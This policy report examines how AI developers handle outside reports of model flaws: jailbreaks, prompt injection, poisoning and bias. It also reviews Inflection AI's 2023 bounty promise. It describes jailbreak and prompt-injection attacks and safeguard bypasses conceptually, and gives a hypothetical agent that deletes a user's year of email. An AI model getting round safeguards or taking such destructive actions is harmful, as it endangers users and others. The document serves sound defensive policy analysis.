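# Vulnerability reporting and researcher protection in AI developers' voluntary frontier safety commitments

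## What a frontier safety commitment is, and how vulnerability reporting works

A frontier safety commitment is a voluntary promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company about how it will manage the severe risks of its most capable models. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* report defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. Such a model might help someone develop a biological weapon, automate an attack on critical infrastructure, or do AI research at the level of a human expert and so speed up other developments. Companies have made these promises since 2023, first in joint pledges to governments and then in longer documents of their own.

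Managing those risks includes hearing about flaws from people outside the company. A student may find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent. A security consultant may find a vulnerability in the servers that run the model. Makers of ordinary software have a well-developed practice for handling such reports, with its own vocabulary and government guidance, and that practice provides a standard for judging what the AI companies have promised.

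### Pledges, frameworks and programme terms

A company's promises about outside reports can sit in three kinds of document, and it is easy to take one for another.

A pledge to a government is short, and several companies agree to the same text. The pledge that the White House announced in July 2023 has eight commitments, each with about a paragraph of explanation. The companies decide almost all the practical details.

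A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements that recur across these documents, such as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and setting conditions for halting development. A channel for outsiders to report flaws is not one of the nine, which suggests that such channels are not standard in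 these frameworks, though some may include one.

Researchers work from the operating terms of a reporting programme. These come as a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is a public statement of how to report a flaw and what to expect in return, or as a bug bounty, under which the organisation pays for reports. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains the difference. An organisation running a bounty pays for certain types of flaw and may admit only selected researchers. Payment attracts people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but it can also attract many poor reports. CISA ordered every federal civilian agency to publish a disclosure policy and left bounties optional.

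A researcher who has just got a chatbot to explain something it should have refused can learn from the company's pledge that it once promised some sort of bounty or contest. She may learn from the framework how dangerous the company considers that subject, and perhaps which safeguard she has defeated. She needs the programme's terms for a reporting address, the rules she has to follow and the company's promise not to sue her. The company can rewrite those terms without changing its framework, so a good bounty page is no evidence of a lasting commitment. Nor can she infer that the company ignores reports because its framework doesn't mention them. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewers grade bug bounties as a form of external testing and frameworks under a separate heading.

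### From the White House pledge to twelve frameworks

The sequence begins with a pledge published on 21 July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The pledge does not name the companies, but Inflection AI, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi, listed Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as its partners in a statement the same day, *The precautionary principle* (2023). Including Inflection AI, there were seven companies.

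Under the fourth commitment, the seven companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. The pledge therefore covered unsafe behaviour by models as well as ordinary software flaws. However, commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a strict reading, the promise to set up new bounties covered no model that was publicly available when the companies made it. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

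Three months later, while preparing to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government asked leading companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas, listed in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One area was "responsible capability scaling", roughly the subject of today's frameworks. Another was a "reporting structure for vulnerabilities", a way for outsiders to identify safety and security issues in an AI system. The same seven companies replied, this time each in its own words.

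Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one as part of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By METR's count, four more companies joined later. These were Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax, based on a comparison of TechRepublic's list of the original sixteen with the twenty companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

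In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI and Inflection had published nothing comparable. Inflection had joined the White House pledge and answered the UK government before signing at Seoul, yet it still had no framework nineteen months later.

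The number has not changed much since, as far as anyone has counted. METR still gave it as twelve in *Featured Research* in late May 2026, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assesses twelve. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Twelve is the best figure for late 2026, though all of these counts would miss a company that published its first framework over the summer.

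The texts of the commitments have changed far more than their number. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023, and five of the nine date from 2026. The commitments are also less voluntary than they were, because California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### How a software flaw gets reported

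Suppose a researcher notices that she can open other customers' invoices by changing one number in a web address. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), she tells the affected organisation first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The standard handbook comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the aim as reducing attackers' advantage while the flaw is being dealt with.

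Once the researcher has found the flaw, she should do only what is needed to confirm that it is real, such as viewing a single invoice. In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts published advice for companies, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It suggests forbidding researchers from copying or altering data, planting malware or taking a service down. It suggests otherwise making the scope of permitted testing as wide as possible, since attackers will not respect arbitrary limits.

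The researcher then reports the flaw to the company privately. The agencies recommend that companies list their contact details in security.txt, a small file at a standard location on their website. The reporting channel should be separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally disclose it. A useful report includes a summary of the flaw and a proof of concept, which is the smallest demonstration that lets someone else reproduce the flaw. The company should reply within a set time, and the agencies suggest two to three business days.

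Staff then triage the report by checking whether it is true and how urgent it is compared with others in the queue. Many reports go no further because nobody can reproduce the problem or the company already has a fix on the way. If the report is valid, engineers prepare a patch or another remedy, such as a changed setting, and ideally let the researcher test it. They should also look for similar flaws, because if invoices leak this way, delivery addresses may too.

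Both sides keep the flaw secret throughout this period, called the embargo, and they negotiate its length. The company wants enough time to get the fix right, but CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently and every extra person who knows about it could leak it. Evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner.

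Publication means issuing an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy, credits the researcher if she agrees, and carries an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of known flaws. The agencies advise against the "silent fix", in which a company repairs a flaw without disclosing it; customers are much less likely to install an update when they don't know what it is for. Updating an online service is easier because the company installs the fix itself. This applies to an AI developer that runs a model only on its own servers, but not to one that lets people download the model.

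### What a neutral coordinator does

When a researcher and a company need a go-between, the researcher can send her report to CERT/CC, whose analysts try to verify it and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw isn't severe enough or they don't have enough staff. If they accept, they contact the company, set an embargo, help develop and test the patch if necessary, and warn other firms whose products depend on the faulty one. They show the company and the researcher a draft before publishing, typically a week or two ahead.

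The default embargo under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is 45 days from the initial report, after which the centre publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists. It will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. If a company never replies, the centre sends a reminder and then publishes. The deadline exists largely so that a company cannot bury a report by ignoring it. The researcher accepts the centre's decision on what it publishes and when, but she remains free to disclose the flaw herself at any time.

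CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* describes when a coordinator helps most. The reporter may be a novice or have no time to chase a company for months, the flaw may threaten critical infrastructure, or the parties may disagree about whether the behaviour is reproducible, whether it has security implications, or how much detail to publish. CERT/CC also handles flaws that affect many companies, and it distinguishes two patterns. In one, a single company makes the fix and others pass it on. In the other, each company has to change its own product. A jailbreak that works on models from several developers looks like the second pattern, and without a coordinator, the researcher who found it would have to write to all of them.

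### Why researchers stay silent or publish at once

Vulnerability reporting depends on researchers who are under no obligation to report. CISA's 2020 directive describes how the lack of a disclosure policy discourages them. Some cannot find out where to send a report, so they look for an employee's personal contact details or decide that reporting isn't worth the trouble. Others report a flaw, hear nothing, and assume that nobody is fixing it. They then go public to pressure the organisation into acting, and the next time they may go public first. Others keep the flaw to themselves because they fear legal action, since many websites sternly warn against unauthorised use.

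Whether the person who finds a flaw stays silent or publishes at once, the organisation loses the time when it knows about the flaw and the public doesn't. Both failures have the same causes. CERT/CC gives the same account from experience in defending its 45-day rule, saying that where no responsible route to publication exists, people who find flaws often feel they have no choice but to publish to coerce the company.

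A safe harbour addresses researchers' legal fears by promising not to take legal action against those who test in good faith within stated rules. In the sample text from CISA and its partners, the company declares such research authorised, which matters under American anti-hacking law, and promises to make that authorisation known if someone else sues the researcher.

### The questions a complete commitment would answer

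Vulnerability reporting practice suggests six questions to ask about any AI company's promise on outside reports. CISA's 2020 directive binds only federal agencies, but it shows how specific the answers can be.

1. Which flaws count? The agencies had to name the systems in scope and the kinds of testing they allowed. An AI company has to settle as well whether a jailbreak counts, or only a hole in its servers.
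2. To whom does the report go? The agencies had to give an address or a web form, accept anonymous reports and open the policy to the general public, not just to researchers they had vetted.
3. By when will the company act? The agencies had to set target times for acknowledging a report, assessing it and resolving it, and to report figures such as the number of valid flaws still open after 90 days.
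4. With what protection does the researcher work? The agencies had to promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over good-faith research.
5. What may she publish? The agencies could ask her to hold back for a reasonable, limited time and could not otherwise restrict her. The 2026 guidance has companies avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements, contracts that forbid a researcher to reveal her findings without the company's consent.
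6. Whom else does the company tell? In the directive this meant reporting to CISA any flaw likely to affect other parties in government or industry. For an AI developer it could mean a government body, rival developers whose models share the weakness, or customers who have built products on the model.

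## Which flaws in an AI model count as vulnerabilities

Makers of ordinary software have a workable definition of a security vulnerability. It is a technical flaw that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, meaning that someone could read data they shouldn't, alter it, or stop the service from running. Thinking Machines Lab, which builds AI models and products, accepts reports of such flaws in its systems under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The flaw that let the researcher open other customers' invoices clearly counts, because it breached confidentiality.

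A model vulnerability is a safety or security flaw in the behaviour of the model itself. For example, a chatbot might help someone make a chemical weapon even though no data has leaked and its servers are working properly. Thinking Machines Lab excludes model safety issues from its vulnerability policy and gives a separate address for reporting them. The UK government's October 2023 paper defines vulnerabilities more broadly, as any safety and security issues that remain unidentified after a company has deployed a system. Companies disagree mostly about whether to include safety issues.

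### Eight classes of model flaw

The UK government suggested eight classes of model vulnerability that companies could choose to accept reports on, but did not require companies to cover any of them.

- Jailbreaks get past a developer's filters or training.
- Prompt injection attacks place instructions in the text a model reads, so that it does what an attacker wants.
- Privacy attacks extract information that should stay private, such as sensitive training data or other users' conversations.
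- Unaddressed misuse opportunities are ways of doing harm with the model that the developer has not yet dealt with.
- Controllability issues, or misalignment, arise when a model uses its abilities in ways that diverge substantially from what users intend.
- Poisoning attacks degrade a model by manipulating the data it learns from.
- Bias and discrimination concern protected characteristics, such as race or sex.
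- Performance issues arise when a model is inadequate for its setting. The paper's example is a healthcare chatbot that gives patients wrong information and harms them.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who carries out the attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the model's rules. In the kind of prompt injection for which OpenAI (2026) pays rewards, a third party's text hijacks someone else's agent, a program that uses a model to take actions on a person's behalf. The victim may only have asked the agent to read a web page.

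A jailbreak gets round a developer's attempt to block a behaviour. If the developer never tried to block it, the same behaviour is an unaddressed misuse opportunity. A company with very few safeguards therefore has few jailbreaks to report, which is a good reason not to treat jailbreaks as the only safety flaws worth reporting.

Ordinary customers can run into controllability, bias and performance problems without an attacker, and these problems are the furthest from what a software engineer would call a vulnerability.

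### Why software practice does not transfer directly

The UK government gave two reasons why companies cannot simply extend their bug bounties to model flaws. It can be unclear how to fix a model flaw once it is found, which may make publishing it less appropriate. It may also be especially hard to specify in advance which flaws qualify.

A company can often fix one reported jailbreak, even if it has no prospect of eliminating jailbreaks altogether. An engineer can usually fix a software flaw by finding and correcting the code responsible, but a model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no equivalent line to correct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that software flaws are generally more straightforward to discover and patch. The same post describes how Anthropic responded when Amazon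 researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then its newest general-release model, in June 2026. In about two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and it reports that this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. However, the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Deciding in advance which flaws qualify has proved difficult in practice. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a valid bug is harder to define because people give models instructions in natural language. The same input may produce different answers, so when staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they are making a mistake, or the behaviour happens once in a hundred attempts. Closely related models can also respond differently, and a problem may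 disappear and return as training changes.

OpenAI rewards reports of a prompt injection only if it succeeds at least half the time. This gives researchers a clear rule, but it excludes an injection that works one time in ten, which would still be useful to an attacker who can reach thousands of people.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines which AI flaws companies treat as vulnerabilities. The three University of Edinburgh researchers first circulated the study as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, and the USENIX Security conference published it in 2026. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for reporting policies in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 documents and searched them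 for any mention of AI flaws.

Of the companies, 96 (36%) had no identifiable reporting channel, and only 48 (18%) named AI security in their policies. Companies that supply models did better than the rest, with about half naming AI flaws and only 8% lacking an identifiable channel.

Among policies that named AI flaws, acceptance varied widely by type of flaw. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies placed each type in or out of scope, and the table shows some of their counts.

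| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
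| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are small: the 27% for jailbreaking is three mentions out of eleven, so one company changing its policy would move it by nine percentage points. They also cover only what companies wrote down. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for example, patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code, although its policy never mentioned AI. The researchers' record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI launched their current AI programmes.

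It makes sense that companies readily accept a flaw that breaks a familiar security rule, whatever part the model played, but are more reluctant when the complaint is about what the model said. Piao and colleagues compare the second case to a spell-checker correcting the grammar of an abusive letter, which nobody would report as a bug. The problem with this comparison is that people often complain about the excluded flaws. Among 2011–2024 incidents involving the companies in the sample, discrimination and toxic content made up 26% and misinformation 15%. The researchers caution that their incident database relies heavily on media reports and may over-represent misinformation.

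Eight companies said they excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, and five because staff could not reproduce it. Only two said they did so because they could not patch it, which is a little surprising given the UK government's emphasis on fixes.

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 companies into three groups. They call 46 of them (17%) proactive because these companies explain how they treat AI flaws or at least where to send them. Another 115 (44%) are silent, meaning their policies don't mention AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are restrictive, though only seven of these explicitly turn AI reports away, and the other 96 have no channel for any kind of flaw. The proactive group includes Google and Meta, which both exclude jailbreaks, so a company can qualify by clearly stating a narrow scope.

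### What the main developers include and exclude

Google opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives examples of what qualifies, and SecurityWeek reports what does not. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for harms that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws, while a separate bounty covers jailbreaks of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models. In mid-2026 Anthropic added a programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

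Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) concentrate on conventional security flaws, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

| Developer | Accepts | Excludes | Where a jailbreak report can go |
|---|---|---|---|
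| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaked proprietary information | Jailbreaks and other content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety impact | Occasional private campaigns, for example on biological risk |
| Anthropic | Technical flaws, plus jailbreaks of particular safeguards | Adversarial testing and content issues, under the disclosure policy | The classifier bounty, the Fable 5 cyber programme, or an email address |
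| Google | Rogue actions, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment issues | Feedback tools inside its products |
| Meta | Conventional security flaws | Jailbreaks and content issues | No dedicated route |
| SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws | Model issues | A safety email address |

OpenAI's and Google's written policies on prompt injection directly contradict each other, but the companies may be closer in practice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google counts a flaw as AI-related when interaction with a model is an integral part of it. An injection that lets a stranger read someone's email would then seem to qualify as data theft, whatever the researcher calls the method.

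OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition turns the UK government's concern about fixes into a test of eligibility, and researchers outside the company will often be unable to tell whether their findings meet it.

### The dispute over jailbreaks

The most important decision about the scope of a vulnerability reporting program is whether to accept reports of jailbreaks, because a researcher who gets past a safeguard against biological weapons has found a flaw in the protection that a frontier safety framework is supposed to ensure.

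After the first year of its AI rewards program, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, which would make it infeasible to mitigate them all. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that researchers kept asking it to include them. It planned to give selected researchers grants to work out how to classify jailbreaks.

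Google's October 2025 reward programme continued to exclude content issues. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not the right format for them, though the company still encourages people to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the feedback tools that Google recommends and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular bad answer. They are not neutral, because their work depends on developers taking such findings seriously. But Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 supports the narrower point that a developer can fix a specific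 jailbreak quickly.

Google's point about the user's own session is its weakest. It holds when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but help with a weapon puts people outside the session at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

Duplicates are a more serious difficulty, because a company that pays per finding could end up paying for endless variations on one trick. But this is only a problem with rewards. A company can accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and then it hardly matters who reported a jailbreak first. Some jailbreaks also matter more than others, however many there are. A developer could accept only universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, or only jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects.

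Google therefore has a reasonable case for excluding most jailbreaks from a bounty program, but a much weaker case for not giving researchers any channel to explain how a serious jailbreak works.

### Four hard cases

Under the UK government's definition, a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability even if it only gets a chatbot to explain something anyone could look up, because the developer tried to prevent the answer and failed. The companies mostly judge a jailbreak by its result. Google (2023) put harmful answers out of scope if they were already available online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks on which a finding scores zero if it takes an attacker no further than existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to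 find the flaw that month would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

This approach is sensible, but it can go wrong in two ways. A model may assemble scattered public facts into instructions that a novice could not have put together, and a rule based on what is "available online" could miss that. Governments may also care about a bypass that yields nothing new. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The bypass would therefore score close to zero on the draft scale.

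A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is a flaw in each of them, but the companies handle it differently. If it unlocks help with cyberattacks, the researcher can submit it to Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5. OpenAI will take it only if a private campaign covers that harm, Google directs her to product feedback, and SpaceXAI offers an email address. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a technical flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each one. The draft severity scale measures how many kinds of attack a jailbreak makes possible, but not how many companies' models share the weakness.

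Bias is harder to demonstrate. If a model marks down a job application from someone with a foreign-sounding name, one answer proves very little. The researcher would have to change only the name, repeat the request many times and compare the results. The UK government's list would cover her finding, but Anthropic excludes content issues from its disclosure policy, and OpenAI wants demonstrable safety or abuse impact. Piao and colleagues found bounty terms introduced in 2024 with specific prices for bias, so paying for such reports is possible. At the largest developers, though, she would probably have to use a general safety address or a feedback button.

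Finally, an agent asked to tidy an inbox might delete a year of messages without anyone having attacked it. The UK government would call this a controllability issue. OpenAI comes closest to accepting it, since it rewards reports of potentially harmful actions by its agents where the harm is plausible and material. Google accepts "rogue actions" but excludes alignment issues, and the deletion could be either. The deletion is an incident, because the harm has already happened, while the vulnerability is whatever would make the agent do it again. To report the vulnerability, a researcher needs more evidence than a single deletion.

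## What Inflection and six other companies promised in 2023

The seven companies made promises about vulnerability reports from outsiders twice in 2023, in the White House pledge of July and in their answers to the UK government in October. Inflection AI's answer deserves the closest attention because it contains a promise with a deadline, and anyone can check what came of it. The pledge and the UK government's own paper are the standard for judging that answer.

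### The wording of the White House pledge

The fourth commitment is based on the view that an AI system may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The text published by the White House lets each company either extend its existing bounty or create a new bounty, contest or prize.

These options differ widely in what they require. A bounty for unsafe behaviour would pay someone who got a chatbot to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A company that added its chatbot to an existing bounty might pay only for security flaws in the chatbot's servers, because the commitment mentions unsafe behaviour only in connection with the new schemes. A single weekend contest would arguably also meet the commitment, which sets no deadline.

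The companies also promised nothing about replies, repairs, legal protection or publication once they received a report. They separately agreed to establish or join a forum for sharing information with each other and with governments, including information about attempts to get round safeguards, but they did not connect this to reports from outsiders.

### What the UK government suggested

The UK government was more specific. Its October paper sets out three practices for vulnerability reporting:

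- Establish a process for managing vulnerabilities, with as wide a scope as necessary. The eight classes of model flaw are the government's suggestions for what this process could accept.
- Establish clear, user-friendly and publicly described ways of receiving reports, either by extending the company's channel for software flaws or by imitating it.
- Develop protocols for coordinated disclosure and for sharing information about flaws.

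The advice on sharing information is the most developed of the three. A company should consider whether news of a flaw would mainly help attackers or help possible victims and people who could build defences. It should publish its rules for deciding who hears about which kinds of flaw, and have a way of telling government authorities, law enforcement and other affected organisations. It should also share general lessons from its programme, such as which rewards worked.

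The government also said that publication may not be justified if a flaw would take a very long time to fix or cannot be fixed at all. This departs from CERT/CC's 45-day rule. The government noted that delayed publication gives the affected organisation an incentive to act. If companies keep unfixable flaws private indefinitely, they lose that incentive for the flaws that are hardest to deal with.

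Legal safe harbour appears in a different chapter, on security controls, in a passage about helping customers use AI systems securely. There the government suggests open lines of communication about product security, including ways for security researchers to report vulnerabilities and "receive legal safe harbour for doing so". Because this suggestion is outside the chapter on vulnerability reporting, a company could follow that whole chapter and offer researchers no legal protection. It could also follow the security chapter and protect only people who report security flaws in its servers, leaving out anyone who tests the model's behaviour. The suggested protection is for reporting a flaw, and the passage doesn't mention the testing needed to find it.

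None of this was binding. The government described the paper as a potential menu of practices, told readers not to treat it as policy that companies must enact, and recommended no particular combination. The vulnerability chapter gives no target times for replying to a report or fixing a flaw. For guidance on disclosure, it refers companies to a toolkit from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency.

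### Inflection's policy, clause by clause

Inflection AI adopted its policy on 30 October 2023, three days after the UK government released its paper. *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) follows the government's nine areas, and Area 7 covers vulnerability reporting.

Inflection begins Area 7 by welcoming the growing recognition that AI security depends on "open channels" for outsiders to disclose vulnerabilities. It then says that since the July pledge it had been running a closed pilot bug bounty, in which it invited security researchers to look for flaws.

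The pilot covered security flaws that put data or infrastructure at risk and vulnerabilities in the model. Inflection's one example of a model vulnerability is susceptibility to "novel prompt engineering approaches", meaning new ways of wording a request so that the model does what it shouldn't. That plainly includes jailbreaks and probably prompt injection. Privacy attacks would presumably count as a risk to data. But the policy did not make clear whether Inflection wanted reports that its chatbot, Pi, was biased, pursued something its user had not asked for, or gave dangerous medical advice.

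Inflection reported that the pilot had already made it better at finding potential issues and quicker at fixing them. The company did not say how many researchers had taken part, what they had found or how long the fixes took. The claim is plausible, but it rests on the company's own account of at most three months' work.

Inflection also wanted to use the pilot to adjust its rules so that the bounty would be as useful as possible to its safety team, which is a sensible reason to start small. It said it intended to open the programme "more widely to the public" before the end of the year, which was two months away. This was only a statement of intent, and Inflection did not say whether "more widely" meant that everyone could take part.

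In the last part of Area 7, Inflection observed that bounty programmes differed on what counts as a model vulnerability and how to weigh its severity. It argued that common standards would let researchers contribute to several programmes and gain experience with different AI systems, and said it was looking for ways to work on this with the industry in the coming months. Later evidence supports Inflection's observation. Piao and colleagues found AI vendors still split over jailbreaks and harmful output two years later, and Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks was still a draft in 2026.

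Inflection did what it had promised in the White House pledge, and probably more. Within about three months it had a bounty that covered the model's behaviour as well as the servers. Under the strict reading of its scope, the pledge did not yet require Inflection to do this.

It did much worse by the UK government's standard. The table compares the paper with Inflection's policy on the practical points a researcher would want to know.

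| Point | UK government's paper | Inflection's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Public contact | A clear, publicly described way to report | None for vulnerabilities; researchers took part by invitation |
| Response time | No figure | Unspecified |
| Fix time | No figure | Unspecified, beyond the claim that the pilot made fixes faster |
| Safe harbour | Suggested for security researchers who report flaws | Unspecified |
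| Publication rules | Published protocols for sharing information about flaws | Unspecified |
| Notice to governments | A way of telling the relevant authorities about flaws | Unspecified for flaws; general support for government channels for reporting on models |

Inflection may have given its invited researchers a contact, deadlines and legal assurances in private. Bounty programmes need rules, and Inflection says elsewhere in its policy that it could not disclose all its security measures. But private terms don't help people who find a flaw without an invitation. Reporting structures exist for those people, because a company can already hire testers. Inflection did hire testers, and the red-teaming part of its policy describes work with mental health professionals and an investigation of biological risks. A closed bounty is more like that work than like the open channels Inflection praised.

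The uninvited researcher might also have been blocked as an attacker. In Area 5, on misuse, Inflection describes round-the-clock monitoring with "tripwire" systems that alert its safety staff to unusual behaviour, such as a pattern of systematic efforts to undermine the model's safety protocols. The staff could then use a full range of tools to block malicious actors. Someone carefully testing whether a jailbreak works across many harmful requests would produce exactly this pattern. Inflection does not explain how staff would distinguish her from an attacker, and its policy gives her no way to identify herself in advance.

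Inflection AI does not seem to have made vulnerability reporting a public priority. When it announced the White House pledge in July, it described only three commitments: red-teaming, openness about its product's limitations, and sharing information with companies and governments. It linked to the full list but did not describe the bounty commitment.

### What became of the bounty

There is no public sign that Inflection opened the bounty by the end of 2023 or later, though it may have invited more researchers without announcing it. There is also no public record of what the pilot found, when it ended, or whether Inflection's search for common standards led to any agreement.

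In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its technical staff under a $650 million licensing deal, according to TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a profile for organisations choosing an AI supplier. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses. The loss of staff could explain why no public bounty followed in 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for a missed deadline in 2023, which had passed more than two months before the deal.

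What remained of the company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but METR lists it among the signatories without a safety framework. The October 2023 policy does not name any level of dangerous ability that would call for stronger safeguards, though it might look like a framework because it starts with responsible scaling and a promise to check a model's safety at each step. Inflection says a model that fails its internal tests cannot launch, but the standards it lists cover harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content. It said it was still expanding its testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

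Pi still exists, and its help centre has a page on reporting security problems, *How do I report insecure behavior or unauthorized access to my data?* Inflection AI asks anyone who believes that someone has accessed their data without permission to send a detailed report to the Pi support team, and says it will look into it "right away". The steps are in a second Inflection AI page, *How do I report a bug, share feedback, or get help*. Phone users open the menu, go to the settings and tap "Help & feedback", while web users find the same link in the sidebar.

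Inflection's reporting page is open to ordinary users, unlike the pilot, but it falls short of a vulnerability disclosure policy. Inflection sends reports to customer support, which CISA and its partners advise against. The page's title includes the words "insecure behavior", but the page covers only exposed data, so someone who finds a jailbreak has to guess that they can use the same form. Inflection mentions no reward, legal protection or deadline for replying.

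Inflection AI's *Terms of Service* (2025), last updated in December, forbid any attempt to bypass the service's moderation and safety measures. They also forbid extracting the model's answers automatically, so researchers can't test efficiently for bias. Neither rule has an exception for research. Inflection alone decides whether a user has broken the rules, and it may suspend an account at any time and for any reason. A researcher who follows the help page's advice to include all relevant details could therefore be giving the company proof that she broke its terms.

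A suspended researcher could at least appeal, since Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* (2025) lets users ask the support team to reconsider a suspension. The same document mentions a safety team that continues to refine the company's policies, so Inflection has kept that function in some form. Users can flag content that breaks the rules, but the document has no procedure for reporting how to make the model produce it.

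These gaps matter beyond Pi because Inflection AI also offers its models to developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use them, and its terms allow developers to build the output into their own products. A flaw in one of its models could therefore appear in a product that carries another company's name, whose users would have no reason to look for Pi's settings menu.

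### How the other six answered

All seven companies answered the UK government's request about vulnerability reporting, and the government's *Policy Updates* (2023) page on the summit website links to their answers. The companies did not all interpret the request the same way.

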